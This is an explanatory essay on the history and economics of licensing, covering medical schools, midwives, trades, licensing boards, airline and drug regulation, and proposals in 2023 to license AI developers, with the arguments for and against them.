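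Black students lost five of their seven medical schools. Flexner thought that only Howard in Washington and Meharry in Nashville were worth developing, and the others had closed by the mid-1920s. Most of the other surviving schools admitted few Black students or none. Women's share of American doctors fell from about 6 per cent in 1910 to less than 5 per cent in 1930. The closures were part of the reason, but many schools that stayed open also limited the number of women or refused them altogether. As places became scarcer, schools could be more selective, and the reforms did not require them to select on ability alone.

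### Did closing the schools save lives?

The school closures offer a way to test Friedman's warning that strict licensing could harm patients by leaving too few doctors.

Clay, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Medical School Closures, Market Adjustment, and Mortality in the Flexner Report Era*, measured each American county's exposure to the closures using its distance from the closed schools, the number of graduates those schools had been producing, and the dates they closed. Closures within 300 miles left a county with 4 per cent fewer doctors per head, even after some doctors had moved and others had put off retiring. Yet death rates fell by 8 per cent among infants and 4 per cent among everyone else.

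These death rates cover the whole population, including people who could no longer find a doctor, so they are a good answer to Friedman. The researchers suggest that having fewer badly trained doctors may have saved lives. That partly vindicates the reformers, but a county average doesn't show how Black residents fared when Black doctors became harder to find, or whether closing only the worst schools would have done as much good.

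Flexner had wanted fewer doctors because many were incompetent, but the profession later sought limits that had less to do with quality. A surplus of competent doctors is mainly a problem for other doctors. Yet in 1997 the AMA, the Association of American Medical Colleges and other medical bodies declared that the country needed to limit the number of doctors to avoid a surplus, according to the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

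### Professional power or confused customers?

In 1952 the Council of State Governments told a story about tradesmen who asked a governor to license their trade. When the governor asked whether they wanted to protect the public or create a monopoly, their spokesman said they were "interested in a little of each."

Law and Kim (2004), in *Specialization and Regulation*, repeat the story and try to work out which motive mattered more. They point out that much of the usual evidence can't settle the question. Whether licensing restricts competition or raises quality, one would expect fewer people to enter the occupation and practitioners to earn more and lobby for the law. The best way to tell the explanations apart is to see whether the service improved.

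Law and Kim studied the licensing of 11 occupations between 1880 and 1930. For eight of them, states with more practitioners per head tended to pass a licensing law sooner, which fits Stigler's view that larger groups have more political influence. More urban states also licensed architects, lawyers, doctors and vets sooner. Stigler would have said this was because practitioners could organise more easily in cities. Law and Kim think cities mattered because people there bought services from strangers, whereas villagers knew their doctor's reputation. The timing of the laws fits both explanations.

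Their evidence on entry is more helpful. Licensing slowed the growth of only four occupations: architects, dentists, doctors and vets. Dentists, doctors and vets sell directly to the public, and their mistakes can be disastrous. By contrast, engineers mostly worked for firms that could judge their work, and barbers' mistakes do little harm. Architects don't fit the pattern, as they admit. Another objection is that barbers may have wanted strict laws as much as dentists did but had less success in getting them.

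Law and Kim then examined medicine. Of seven requirements that states imposed on doctors, only the four-year medical degree and the two years of college before it clearly reduced the number of doctors. These were also among the requirements most likely to produce better doctors. States with stricter rules had fewer infant deaths and fewer deaths from childbirth and appendicitis, all of which a competent doctor could help prevent. They did not have fewer deaths from cancer, which doctors could do little about, or from diabetes, even though doctors could treat it with insulin after 1922.

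These results are only suggestive. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* that Law and Kim had figures on deaths in childbirth for only two years, 1920 and 1930, so another change in the stricter states could explain the difference.

Law and Kim also found no sign that stricter rules raised doctors' incomes. Friedman and Simon Kuznets had argued in 1945 that licensing explained why doctors earned more than dentists, even after allowing for doctors' longer training. Law and Kim used the same survey, which covered 1929 to 1932, but compared incomes between states. By then, the states differed only over a few requirements, such as whether a doctor needed an internship. If licensing had already made doctors scarce nationwide, it would have raised their incomes in every state, and a comparison between states would have missed the effect.

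More surprisingly, stricter licensing was associated with more malpractice cases in state appeal courts, perhaps because it gave patients a clearer standard to hold their doctor to. Doctors were united in opposing the growth of such lawsuits, so this effect is hard to count as a benefit to them, though they may not have foreseen it when they lobbied for licensing.

Carollo and colleagues (revised June 2026) used much more data, covering more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020, and found support for both explanations. States were more likely to license work in which a mistake could seriously harm a customer, and tended to license it earlier. They were also more likely to regulate an occupation when immigration brought it new competitors.

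In the same study, across nine large occupations, the probability that a state regulated an occupation rose by more than 20 percentage points within five years after practitioners founded a state professional association. Some practitioners may have organised because a law already seemed within reach, which would make the effect look larger than it was. Founding a national association did not have a similar effect, which makes sense because state legislatures write most licensing laws.

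According to Carollo and colleagues, states later extended licensing to occupations where the safety argument was weaker. States also replaced more than half of their registration and certification rules with licences, but seldom repealed a licence. So a profession that accepts a milder rule may well get a licence later, and will then probably keep it.

### Midwives and the doctors who wanted to replace them

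In 1900 midwives delivered about half of American babies. Puerperal fever, an infection that birth attendants often carried on their hands and clothes, caused nearly half of maternal deaths. Doctors blamed the midwives, and many wanted to abolish them. Yet studies at the time found more deaths among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors often came straight from patients with infectious diseases, and many used forceps too readily.

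Doctors had an obvious commercial interest in abolishing midwifery. Many midwives were Black or foreign-born and had too little political influence to fight back. Some doctors conceded that abolition was impractical and called for licensing instead, and 16 states introduced it between 1900 and 1920.

Midwife licensing seems to have saved lives, whatever the doctors' motives. Anderson and colleagues compared changes in deaths in childbirth from 1900 to 1940 between states that introduced licensing and states that didn't. Licensing reduced deaths by 7 to 8 per cent, or roughly 50 for every 100,000 births, from an average of about 650. If midwives delivered 40 per cent of babies and only their patients benefited, deaths among those patients fell by about 18 per cent.

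The researchers found that deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth did not fall after licensing, which suggests that better hygiene in general does not explain the fall in deaths in childbirth. Deaths in childbirth fell by a similar amount in cities that had licensed midwives before their states did. The effect was larger in urban areas, where officials enforced the laws more strictly.

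Some of the laws required very little. Mississippi judged midwives on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, and on whether they were known to call a doctor in difficult cases. California, Washington and Wisconsin required midwives to graduate from a school of midwifery and pass an examination. Even the least strict laws reduced deaths by about 5 per cent. The estimated benefit was larger where midwives had to graduate, but the difference could have been due to chance.

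A midwife could quickly learn the most valuable lessons, which were to keep clean, interfere as little as possible and know when to send for help. That may be why the easier licences worked. They don't seem to have reduced the number of professional midwives either, although the census missed many of the untrained women who helped their neighbours. It is unclear whether the states needed licences at all. North Carolina didn't license midwives until 1935, but it had already required them to wash their hands before touching a patient.

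Midwife licensing can also increase choice where the law previously kept midwives out. In a study of American births from 1989 to 2021, Kiser found that home births rose by 20 to 30 per cent when states began licensing midwives who were not nurses. Kiser found little evidence that licensing affected the health of mothers or babies.

### Electricians, opticians and home repairs

Economists can measure the effects of licensing more easily today because neighbouring states often treat the same job differently. Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana doesn't, and Arizona licenses electricians but New Mexico doesn't. Kleiner and Soltas treat such differences as largely arbitrary and use them to estimate what would happen if a state licensed everyone in an occupation instead of nobody. They estimate that wages would rise by 15 per cent and hours per worker by 3 per cent, but the number of workers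 would fall by 29 per cent.

"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that licensing destroys 12 per cent of an occupation's value to workers and customers combined. Customers think the service improves, but they value the improvement at only about $8 for every $10 that licensing adds to the bill. Workers bear about 70 per cent of the total loss, because their higher wages make up for only about 60 per cent of the cost of the extra training.

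Grandfathering can explain why workers campaign for licensing even if it leaves them worse off. People already in the occupation get the higher wages without having to do the training, while later entrants have to pay for it.

These estimates leave out some of the harm that licences are supposed to prevent. Kleiner and Soltas measure quality by what customers will pay, which doesn't count a passer-by injured by a badly built wall or a danger the customer doesn't know about. Their main results also don't cover doctors, because every state licenses them. When they extend the pattern to jobs that every state licenses, they predict that licensing would make customers willing to pay 50 per cent more, enough to make it worthwhile. But no state leaves those jobs unlicensed, so the prediction can't be checked by comparing states.

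*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) examined whether customers care about licences, using more than a million requests on a website where plumbers, painters and other professionals bid for jobs. A professional could upload proof of a licence, and the site displayed a badge after checking it, typically about six days later. The length of the delay was effectively random, so the researchers could isolate the effect of the badge. The badge had no detectable effect on whether a customer hired the professional, whereas a first review made hiring more likely. In a separate survey, fewer than 1 per cent of people who had recently paid for home improvements put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

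Customers may have assumed that everyone had a licence, so the researchers also compared strict rules with looser ones. Oregon required pest controllers to be at least 18, pass two exams and pay $206. Rhode Island required plumbers to be at least 22, pass two exams, pay $737, take classes and have five years' experience. A difference in strictness of roughly that size was associated with 2.2 per cent fewer bids for each job and 3.2 per cent higher prices. For jobs likely to cost more than $1,000, prices were about 21 per cent higher.

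Customers got no measurable benefit in return. They were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the site again. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues also report some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes. But reviews are a poor guide to dangers that customers can't see. Someone may give five stars to an electrician who was cheap and punctual but left wiring behind the wall that will start a fire ten years later. Such fires may be too rare to show up even in a very large set of reviews.

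### Why the results differ

The studies of midwives and home repairs are both careful, but they reach nearly opposite conclusions, partly because the licences served very different purposes.

| | Midwives, 1900–1940 | Home repairs online |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that a licence might prevent | Deaths of mothers, many from an avoidable infection | Mostly poor workmanship, with an occasional serious accident |
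| What customers could find out for themselves | Little beyond what neighbours told them | Prices, ratings and reviews |
| What the licence required | Often cleanliness and knowing when to call a doctor | Exams, fees, a minimum age and years of experience |
| What the researchers compared | Licensing with no licensing | Stricter licensing with looser licensing |

Introducing a licence can remove the worst practitioners, but making it harder to get may then achieve very little. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2000 study in which Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle compared the teeth of US Air Force recruits. Recruits who had grown up in states with the strictest rules for dentists had no better teeth than the others, and the study found some evidence that strict rules raised prices. Dentists' mistakes can do serious harm, so a stricter licence doesn't necessarily help even when the work is dangerous.

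The test also has to measure skills that matter to the work. A midwife who learns to wash her hands will infect fewer patients. Minding the Campus' *Licensing's Quiet Tyranny* (2025) describes Omar Mahmoud, an Arabic-speaking US Army veteran who moved to Tennessee after more than thirty years as a barber. The state's barbering board refused him an interpreter, and he failed its English-only exam twice. When he asked for help, one member suggested he take it "like, eight more times", and the board unanimously denied him a licence. The exam may have kept out a good barber because his English was poor.

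### Who sits on the boards?

State legislatures decide which occupations need a licence, but they usually leave the details to boards made up mostly of people in the occupation. Board members know the work, whereas an official without medical training would struggle to judge a surgeon. Vanderbilt Law School describes the arrangement as a "grand bargain", in which a profession avoids government interference and in return regulates itself for the public's safety. The risk is that practitioners also decide who may compete with them.

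That risk led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). According to the Federalist Society, a conservative legal organisation, six of the board's eight members were dentists elected by other dentists, one was a dental hygienist and one represented consumers. In 2003, non-dentists began whitening teeth in salons and shopping-mall kiosks. Dentists complained, and the board sent 47 letters ordering 29 of these businesses to stop. The businesses stopped, and the makers of over-the-counter whitening products left the state.

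State law did not say whether whitening teeth counted as dentistry. The board could have asked a court to stop anyone it suspected of practising dentistry illegally, but the letters worked without a judge ruling on the question. SCOTUSblog reports that the board also encouraged mall operators to evict the kiosks. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote in his opinion, quoted by FindLaw, that few of the dentists' complaints "warned of possible harm to consumers" and that most were about the low prices.

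The evidence on teeth whitening meets most of the standard that Carpenter and Moss set for proving capture. It shows what the dentists wanted, what the board did for them and how the market changed. Whitening may still carry some risk, but the dentists seldom mentioned it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition law, ordered the board to stop. The board replied that it was part of the state, whose actions are generally exempt from competition law. The Supreme Court rejected this argument by six votes to three. According to the ABA Journal's *SCOTUS smiles on nondentist teeth whiteners, allows antitrust action against dentistry board*, a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is exempt only when the state has clearly adopted the restriction as its policy and actively supervises how the board carries it out. In dissent, Justice Samuel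 Alito argued that the board's status as a state agency was enough to exempt it.

### Strict with newcomers, lenient with members

The law professor Rebecca Allensworth identified 1,790 state licensing boards in earlier work. For *The Licensing Racket* (2025), she attended board meetings and spent hundreds of hours interviewing board members and applicants. She concludes that boards make it too hard to enter many occupations, yet often fail to deal with practitioners who have behaved badly.

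Licensing boards also discipline professionals, a less familiar part of their work. Allensworth and Gallagher point out in *Doctors Playing Lawyers* that judges and juries decide most legal accusations in America, but when someone accuses a doctor of dangerous practice, other doctors on the board decide whether the accused keeps the licence. Board members in professions other than law have no experience of deciding cases or making policy.

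In *The Fallen Professional*, an extract from the book, Allensworth (2025) mentions a growing spreadsheet of "bad actors" whom boards had punished only lightly. Some boards put disciplinary records online, but few customers know to look, and many assume that anyone who still has a licence must have a fairly clean record. In such cases the licence gives customers false confidence, and they may take less care than if nobody had one.

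A board of practitioners has reasons to be strict with newcomers and lenient with colleagues. Refusing an applicant removes a possible competitor, and the customers who would have used that person never find out. Striking off a colleague ends a career, which board members can easily imagine happening to them, and the colleague may hire a lawyer to fight the decision. An entry exam also does little to prevent misconduct, because a doctor who passes at 28 can start overprescribing opioids at 50.

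Allensworth's cases don't show how often boards get these decisions wrong, since a board that lets a dangerous nurse keep practicing makes a more striking story than one that quietly removes her. But the public can learn very little from a profession's entry standards about how well it protects patients from practitioners who are already licensed, as the cases demonstrate.

The 2015 ruling was supposed to make states supervise their boards. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns against licensing restrictions, says in *A decade later, state licensing boards still rig the system* that most states have done little more than appoint an official to approve whatever the boards decide. Some states have gone further, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing* recommends following Mississippi, where the governor can review licensing rules, and Idaho, Nebraska and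 Ohio, where sunset laws force legislators to reconsider such rules periodically. Sunset laws may be useful because states rarely repeal a licence otherwise.

These reforms mostly address barriers to entry. Competition law can help a teeth-whitener whom a board has driven out of business, but it can't help patients when the board lets a dangerous dentist keep working, because that decision doesn't exclude a competitor.

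## Have aviation and drug approvals raised safety, and at what cost to new firms?

A professional board uses the same licence to test competence and to decide who may compete, so it is hard to tell which purpose the licence serves. American aviation comes closer to a controlled comparison because it separated the two. For forty years an airline had to show that its aircraft and crews were safe to get one licence, and that the public needed its service to get another. In 1978 Congress abolished most of the public-need requirement and kept the safety requirement.

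### An industry that asked for safety rules

In the early 1920s no federal law stopped anyone from building an aeroplane and selling rides in it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 led to compulsory licences for pilots and aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2012), which issues those licences today, says President Coolidge signed the Act at the urging of industry leaders, who believed aeroplanes could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action. A 1925 law had opened airmail to private contractors and drawn big business into aviation. The Coolidge Foundation believes this made some kind of federal regulation inevitable.

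William MacCracken, a lawyer who had been a flying instructor during the First World War, helped to write the Act while he sat on the board of the National Aeronautical Association, and then ran the licensing system. Despite this apparent industry influence, incumbents got little protection beyond a few months' grace. According to the FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr*, people already flying could carry on while officials considered their applications, but only until July 1927.

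Other terms of the U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* also favoured newcomers. If officials refused an application, the applicant could demand a public hearing within 20 days, and the refusal became invalid if the government missed its deadlines. The Secretary of Commerce could not grant anyone an exclusive right to an airway or airport. He also had to investigate accidents and publish their causes, so that airlines could learn from each other's crashes.

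It is hard to say how many lives the early licences saved, because the same officials were also putting up light and radio beacons, which would have made flying safer regardless of who held a licence.

### The licence that kept airlines out

The government first favoured the large airlines through its mail contracts. In 1930 the postmaster general asked MacCracken, by then back in private practice, to chair meetings with the large carriers about who should fly the mail. Most of the contracts went to three companies, and smaller operators complained. A new postmaster general cancelled all the contracts in 1934.

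The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 gave the large airlines more lasting protection. It put entry, exit, routes and fares under federal control, according to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*. The agency that ran the system became the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1940. A grandfather clause let sixteen "trunk" airlines, which flew the main long-distance routes, keep their existing routes. The reasoning at the time, according to FindLaw (1998), was that a young industry competing with the railways needed protection and subsidy to develop.

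| | Safety licence | Entry licence |
|---|---|---|
| Began | 1926 | 1938 |
| What the airline had to show | Its aircraft and crews met safety standards | The public needed its service on that route |
| Who could get one | Anyone who met the standards | Only an airline the board chose to admit |
| After 1978 | Stayed | Congress phased it out |

Stigler had noticed by 1971 that the board had never admitted a new long-distance carrier, and it admitted none before regulation ended. According to the Heritage Foundation's 1970s report *Airline Deregulation*, 79 airlines had applied for trunk certificates since 1950, many of them offering lower fares, and none had succeeded. Air travel had grown more than 240-fold since 1938. Dozens of smaller airlines started up, but they could not fly the major interstate routes. Yesterday's Airlines' *The Regulated Era 1938-1978* describes one obstacle. An applicant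 had to prove that it could provide the service, which was nearly impossible for an airline that had never flown. By 1978 mergers had reduced the sixteen trunk airlines to ten.

An airline that flew only within one state did not need the board's permission, though it did need federal safety certification. In the mid-1970s Pacific Southwest Airlines flew passengers from Los Angeles to San Francisco for less than half what interstate carriers charged from Boston to Washington, a trip of similar length. The comparison helped persuade senators that the entry licence raised fares.

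### What happened after 1978

President Carter signed the Airline Deregulation Act on 24 October 1978 (Keller, 2018, *40 Years of Airline Deregulation*). Under the Act, a new airline no longer had to prove that the public needed another airline, but it still had to satisfy the government that it was fit to operate and get a safety certificate from the FAA.

New airlines soon appeared. Southwest, which until then had flown only within Texas, opened its first interstate route in 1979 and later became one of the country's four largest airlines. Most of the other newcomers failed or were taken over. People Express, the best known of them, began flying in 1981 and had disappeared by 1987. Incumbents also kept some advantages that did not come from the board. In 1985, for instance, the government let airlines keep, and sell, the take-off and landing slots they already held at four crowded airports.

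The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2006 that the median fare had fallen by almost 40 per cent since 1980, after inflation, and that the average number of competitors on a route had risen from 2.2 to 3.5. Fares were already falling before deregulation in 1978, because jets were cheaper to run than the aircraft they replaced, so deregulation can't explain the whole drop. The economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston tried to allow for this, and estimated that fares were 22 per cent lower than they would have been under continued regulation.

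Defenders of the entry licence had warned that airlines fighting to survive would skimp on maintenance. Alfred Kahn, the economist who chaired the board just before deregulation, later found that accident rates from 1979 to 1990 were 20 to 45 per cent lower than in the six or twelve years before, depending on the measure. Accident rates had been falling for decades, so this doesn't show that competition made flying safer. But if the entry licence had been doing much for safety, the improvement would probably have slowed or stopped without it.

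The worry about maintenance had some basis. The economist Nancy Rose found in 1990 that airlines, especially smaller ones, had more accidents after less profitable years. But officials can respond by inspecting struggling airlines more often, which costs far less than keeping every airline profitable at passengers' expense.

*Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes licensing AI models in a similar way, cites aviation's later safety record. Two people died on scheduled flights by US airlines between 2010 and 2022, when those airlines operated about ten million flights a year. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington and killed 67 people.

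### When the manufacturer checks its own aircraft

Safety licensing has also had failures. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called MCAS could push the nose down when it sensed that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing left it out of the pilots' manual. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

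Boeing's own employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf. Such delegation is as old as the licence itself, since the 1926 Act let the government accept reports from a manufacturer's qualified staff. It makes sense because the people who designed an aircraft understand it best, and the FAA could never hire enough engineers to repeat all their work. Accident rates also fell for decades while delegation was in use, so it can't be enough by itself to cause disasters.

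The regulator depends on what the manufacturer chooses to mention. Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS because it wanted to spare its customers the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. In 2021 the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system, though a jury acquitted the one who was tried. The FAA also made a serious mistake. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying until after the second crash.

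Boeing also had an advantage over any newcomer because the FAA treated the MAX as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967. Boeing did not have to show that every unchanged part met the latest standards, while a new manufacturer would have had to certify a whole aircraft. This mild form of grandfathering gave Boeing a reason to keep modifying an old design instead of starting again.

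### How drugs came to need approval

American drug licensing also began with a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid medicine for sore throats after testing it for flavour, appearance and smell but not for toxicity. It contained a chemical used in antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required manufacturers to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

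The sedative thalidomide tested that law. It caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide, many of them in West Germany, where companies could sell drugs without official approval. In the United States, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application inadequate, and the drug never went on sale there as a sedative. But the law let companies hand out unapproved drugs for research with almost no supervision. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, reports that about 20,000 American patients received thalidomide this way, and that ten babies with deformities were born to women who took it early in pregnancy.

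Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which still provide the basic framework. A company tests a new substance in the laboratory and on animals, then sends the FDA the results with a plan for human trials. If the trials go well, it applies for approval. Approval now requires evidence that the drug is safe and "adequate and well-controlled investigations" showing that it works. Under the 1962 law, applications are also no longer approved automatically after 60 days. One company's application for a new drug in 1938 ran to 27 pages, while its application for an anaesthetic in 1968 ran to about 72,000.

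The FDA also had to apply the new effectiveness test to drugs it had approved since 1938, rather than grandfathering them. By 1984 it had judged more than 1,000 of about 3,400 products ineffective.

### Peltzman's estimate and the replies

Sam Peltzman published a cost-benefit study of the 1962 law in 1973. He used data from before the law to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on demand for medicine, then predicted how many new drugs companies would have introduced without the law. The actual number was far lower, and he attributed the entire gap to the law. He estimated that the law saved consumers about $100 million a year by reducing spending on useless drugs, but cost them $300–400 million through the loss of new drugs and of information about them, and another $50 million through weaker competition. By his estimates, the net cost to consumers was $250–350 million a year.

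Peltzman's estimate of the benefit depends on how many drugs had been ineffective. He inferred this partly from sales, reasoning that doctors who had been fooled would stop prescribing a drug once they had experience of it, and mostly they didn't stop. Expert ratings he consulted suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of new drugs were ineffective. The FDA's much higher figure covers a wider group of products, including combinations of old ingredients, so the two don't strictly conflict. But many of the products the FDA judged ineffective had sold for years, which makes sales a doubtful guide to whether a drug works.

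FDA officials told a Senate hearing in 1973 that the decline had begun before 1962 and that the number of important new drugs had held steady. They also objected to putting a dollar value on a child born without arms or legs. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Americans were missing. Peltzman mentioned two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, but said his argument did not depend on a list, because it also concerned drugs nobody had developed. Practolol damaged some patients' eyes, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. But delay was a real problem. The FDA approved no new heart drugs between 1968 and 1972, and its staff told Seidman that one sceptical official had been able to block them.

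Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, tried more carefully to isolate the law's effect. They objected that Peltzman had counted other possible causes as regulation, including a shortage of good research ideas and greater caution after thalidomide. They compared the United States with Britain, where those causes should also have applied but companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell to about a third in Britain and to about a sixth in the United States. The researchers concluded that regulation had multiplied the cost of each new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, a large effect but far too small to explain the whole decline.

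None of this shows that drug licensing as a whole did more harm than good. The 1938 law stopped thalidomide from going on sale in America as a sedative, and Peltzman's figures cover only the stricter law that followed.

### Fewer firms, and faster approval for the big ones

The higher cost hurt small companies most. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon counted the companies that introduced new drugs before and after 1962.

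| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs introduced | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Firms that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of sales of new drugs | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

When there are fewer new drugs, fewer firms will have one, so the figure in the second row would have fallen somewhat anyway. The third row is harder to explain this way, because the four largest firms' share of sales of new drugs had doubled while their share of all drug sales in the country had not risen. Large multinationals could also launch a drug abroad and earn money from it while they waited for the FDA.

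The FDA has approved large firms' drugs faster than small firms' drugs. In *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004) studied 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. After 15 months, the FDA had approved more than 40 per cent of the drugs from the largest firms but only 15 per cent of those from small ones.

Stigler would have inferred capture from that gap. Daniel Carpenter, who with David Moss set out the standard of proof for capture, argues in Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, that a neutral regulator would produce one too. In his model, the harm that officials have observed by time t is

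X(t) = μt + σz(t),

where μ is the product's true danger, σ measures how noisy the evidence is, and z(t) is random, with a variance of t. Dividing by t gives an estimate of μ whose typical error is σ/√t, so officials must watch four times as long to halve it. Approving a dangerous drug would do lasting damage to the agency's reputation, so officials wait until they are sure enough. They start out surer about a company whose earlier drugs they have reviewed. That company can get a faster answer even if its safety record is slightly worse than average.

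The data fit this account fairly well. Familiarity explained 30 to 55 per cent of the large firms' advantage. Adding the FDA's tendency to hurry the first treatments for a disease, when patients press hardest, raised this to as much as 70 per cent. The researchers found no consistent sign that political influence mattered, but they had to use lobbying figures from 1997 and 1998 to represent the whole period. But *Arbiter of science* (2012) found that, among 839 approved applications, firms with a high scientific reputation got faster approval, and that a reputation in unrelated fields helped more than one in the drug's own field.

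A small firm waits longer in either case, and has less money to cover the delay. The FDA can reduce this disadvantage. Since 2012 it has given intensive advice during development to companies with especially promising drugs. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) reports a study in which this advice shortened the last stage of development most for less experienced firms, and the drugs were as safe as similar ones that went through the ordinary process.

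### Does approval create confidence?

Carpenter also thinks that cost-benefit studies like Peltzman's miss that drug companies might sell much less if patients and doctors had no reason to trust a new pill. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff (2010), in *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence*, modelled a regulator who admits products on the basis of experiments, much like a competent inspector in Akerlof's market for used cars. Approval removes some of the worst products and forces companies to produce information about the rest, so people become more willing to try what remains.

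The theory is plausible, but sales after 1962 don't clearly support it. The average new drug's market share fell from about 0.09 per cent in 1957–61 to 0.07 per cent in 1967–71, based on figures from Grabowski and colleagues. Peltzman also found weaker demand for new drugs after the law. Confidence may have mattered more in 1938, when buyers had just learned that a medicine could contain antifreeze.

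The model also assumes that the experiments are unbiased, that others can observe them, and that nobody can predict the results. A regulator with poor tests could lead people to trust the products it approves more than they should.

### Why the tests could work

Safety problems with aircraft and drugs are unusually easy to study. A crash is hard to hide, and investigators can usually recover the wreckage and flight recorders. Since 1967, crash investigators have worked for a separate agency, which is now independent of the department that regulates airlines, so they can blame the regulator as well as the airline.

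Drugs often fail less visibly than aircraft. Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the birth defects were so rare and striking, but extra heart attacks among older patients look like any others. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999. Its maker withdrew it in 2004, after a trial revealed the harm by comparing patients taking Vioxx with patients taking a placebo. Those on Vioxx had more heart attacks and strokes.

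Approval also can't rule out rare harms, because trials can be too small to reveal them. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26 per cent chance of including a death from it. A 95 per cent chance would require about 30,000 patients. The FDA therefore continues to collect reports of harm once a drug is on sale.

Drug companies run and pay for most of their own trials, so the data are not fully independent. But they must usually send the FDA their trial plans before they know the results, and FDA staff can reanalyse the data and inspect the clinics.

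Test results are useful only if the product stays the same. A pill sold ten years after its trial should contain the same dose of the same substance, and the manufacturer needs permission for any important change in how it makes the drug. The first safety analysis of Boeing's MCAS assumed that the system could move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during certification, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for assessing the system learned of the change only after the Lion Air crash.

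## Who has asked for licensing of AI developers?

Leaders of the young aircraft industry urged the American government to license them in the 1920s, and some leaders of the AI industry did the same in 2023. On 16 May that year Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Senate subcommittee. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he asked Congress to create an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could enforce safety standards and take licences away.

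OpenAI had a strong market position to protect. It had launched ChatGPT less than six months earlier, and few companies had a model to match GPT-4, which it had released in March. The licence Altman proposed would have applied to OpenAI, but also to any company close to catching up. Microsoft soon proposed a similar licence, covering data centres as well as large models. It had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models.

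People who don't sell AI models also wanted licensing. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, called for a licensing regime that would stop developers from freely sharing the most capable models. Anderljung and colleagues cite a January 2022 poll in which 52 per cent of Americans supported approval of certain AI systems by a regulator like the FDA, and a later poll in which 70 per cent did.

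The same paper contains the most detailed early proposal. Seven of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, though a note explained that neither the authors nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it. Under the proposal, a licence to deploy a model widely would require the developer to show compliance with a set of safety standards, much as a drug company does. A licence to develop a model might require the developer to protect it from theft, keep a register of safety incidents and assess the risks before training.

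Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing could be excessive for the models of 2023, and justified only for the riskiest activities, where milder rules seemed inadequate. They suggested waiting periods before officials could take jobs with companies they had regulated, and subsidies to help small developers comply. The Stationers never offered to subsidise their rivals. Subsidies are easy to suggest, but a plan meant purely to keep out competitors would be unlikely to include them.

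In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had led the hearing at which Altman testified, published a framework for a licensing law. An independent body would have licensed companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Licence holders would have had to test their models before release and report incidents. Some small firms, such as small facial-recognition companies, could have needed a licence under this framework but not under Altman's proposal. Congress never enacted the framework.

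### The first objections

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen, an investor whose firm funds many AI startups, replied to the calls for regulation with Yandle's story of the bootleggers and Baptists. He cast people who sincerely feared AI as the Baptists, and chief executives who wanted a government-protected cartel as the bootleggers. His own firm also stood to gain if startups escaped regulation.

Tom Wheeler, who wrote the Brookings article, chaired the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million radio licences. In his experience, licences benefited their holders more than the public. Broadcasters originally accepted duties to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, but they later persuaded regulators to weaken or remove many of those duties, and they kept their channels. Wheeler expected AI companies to use licences in the same way.

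He also doubted that a licence could control AI while anyone could download an open-weight model. The FCC uses vehicles that trace radio signals to find pirate stations. One station it shut down during his time there was a laptop connected to a cheap transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. An unlicensed copy of an AI model emits no such signal.

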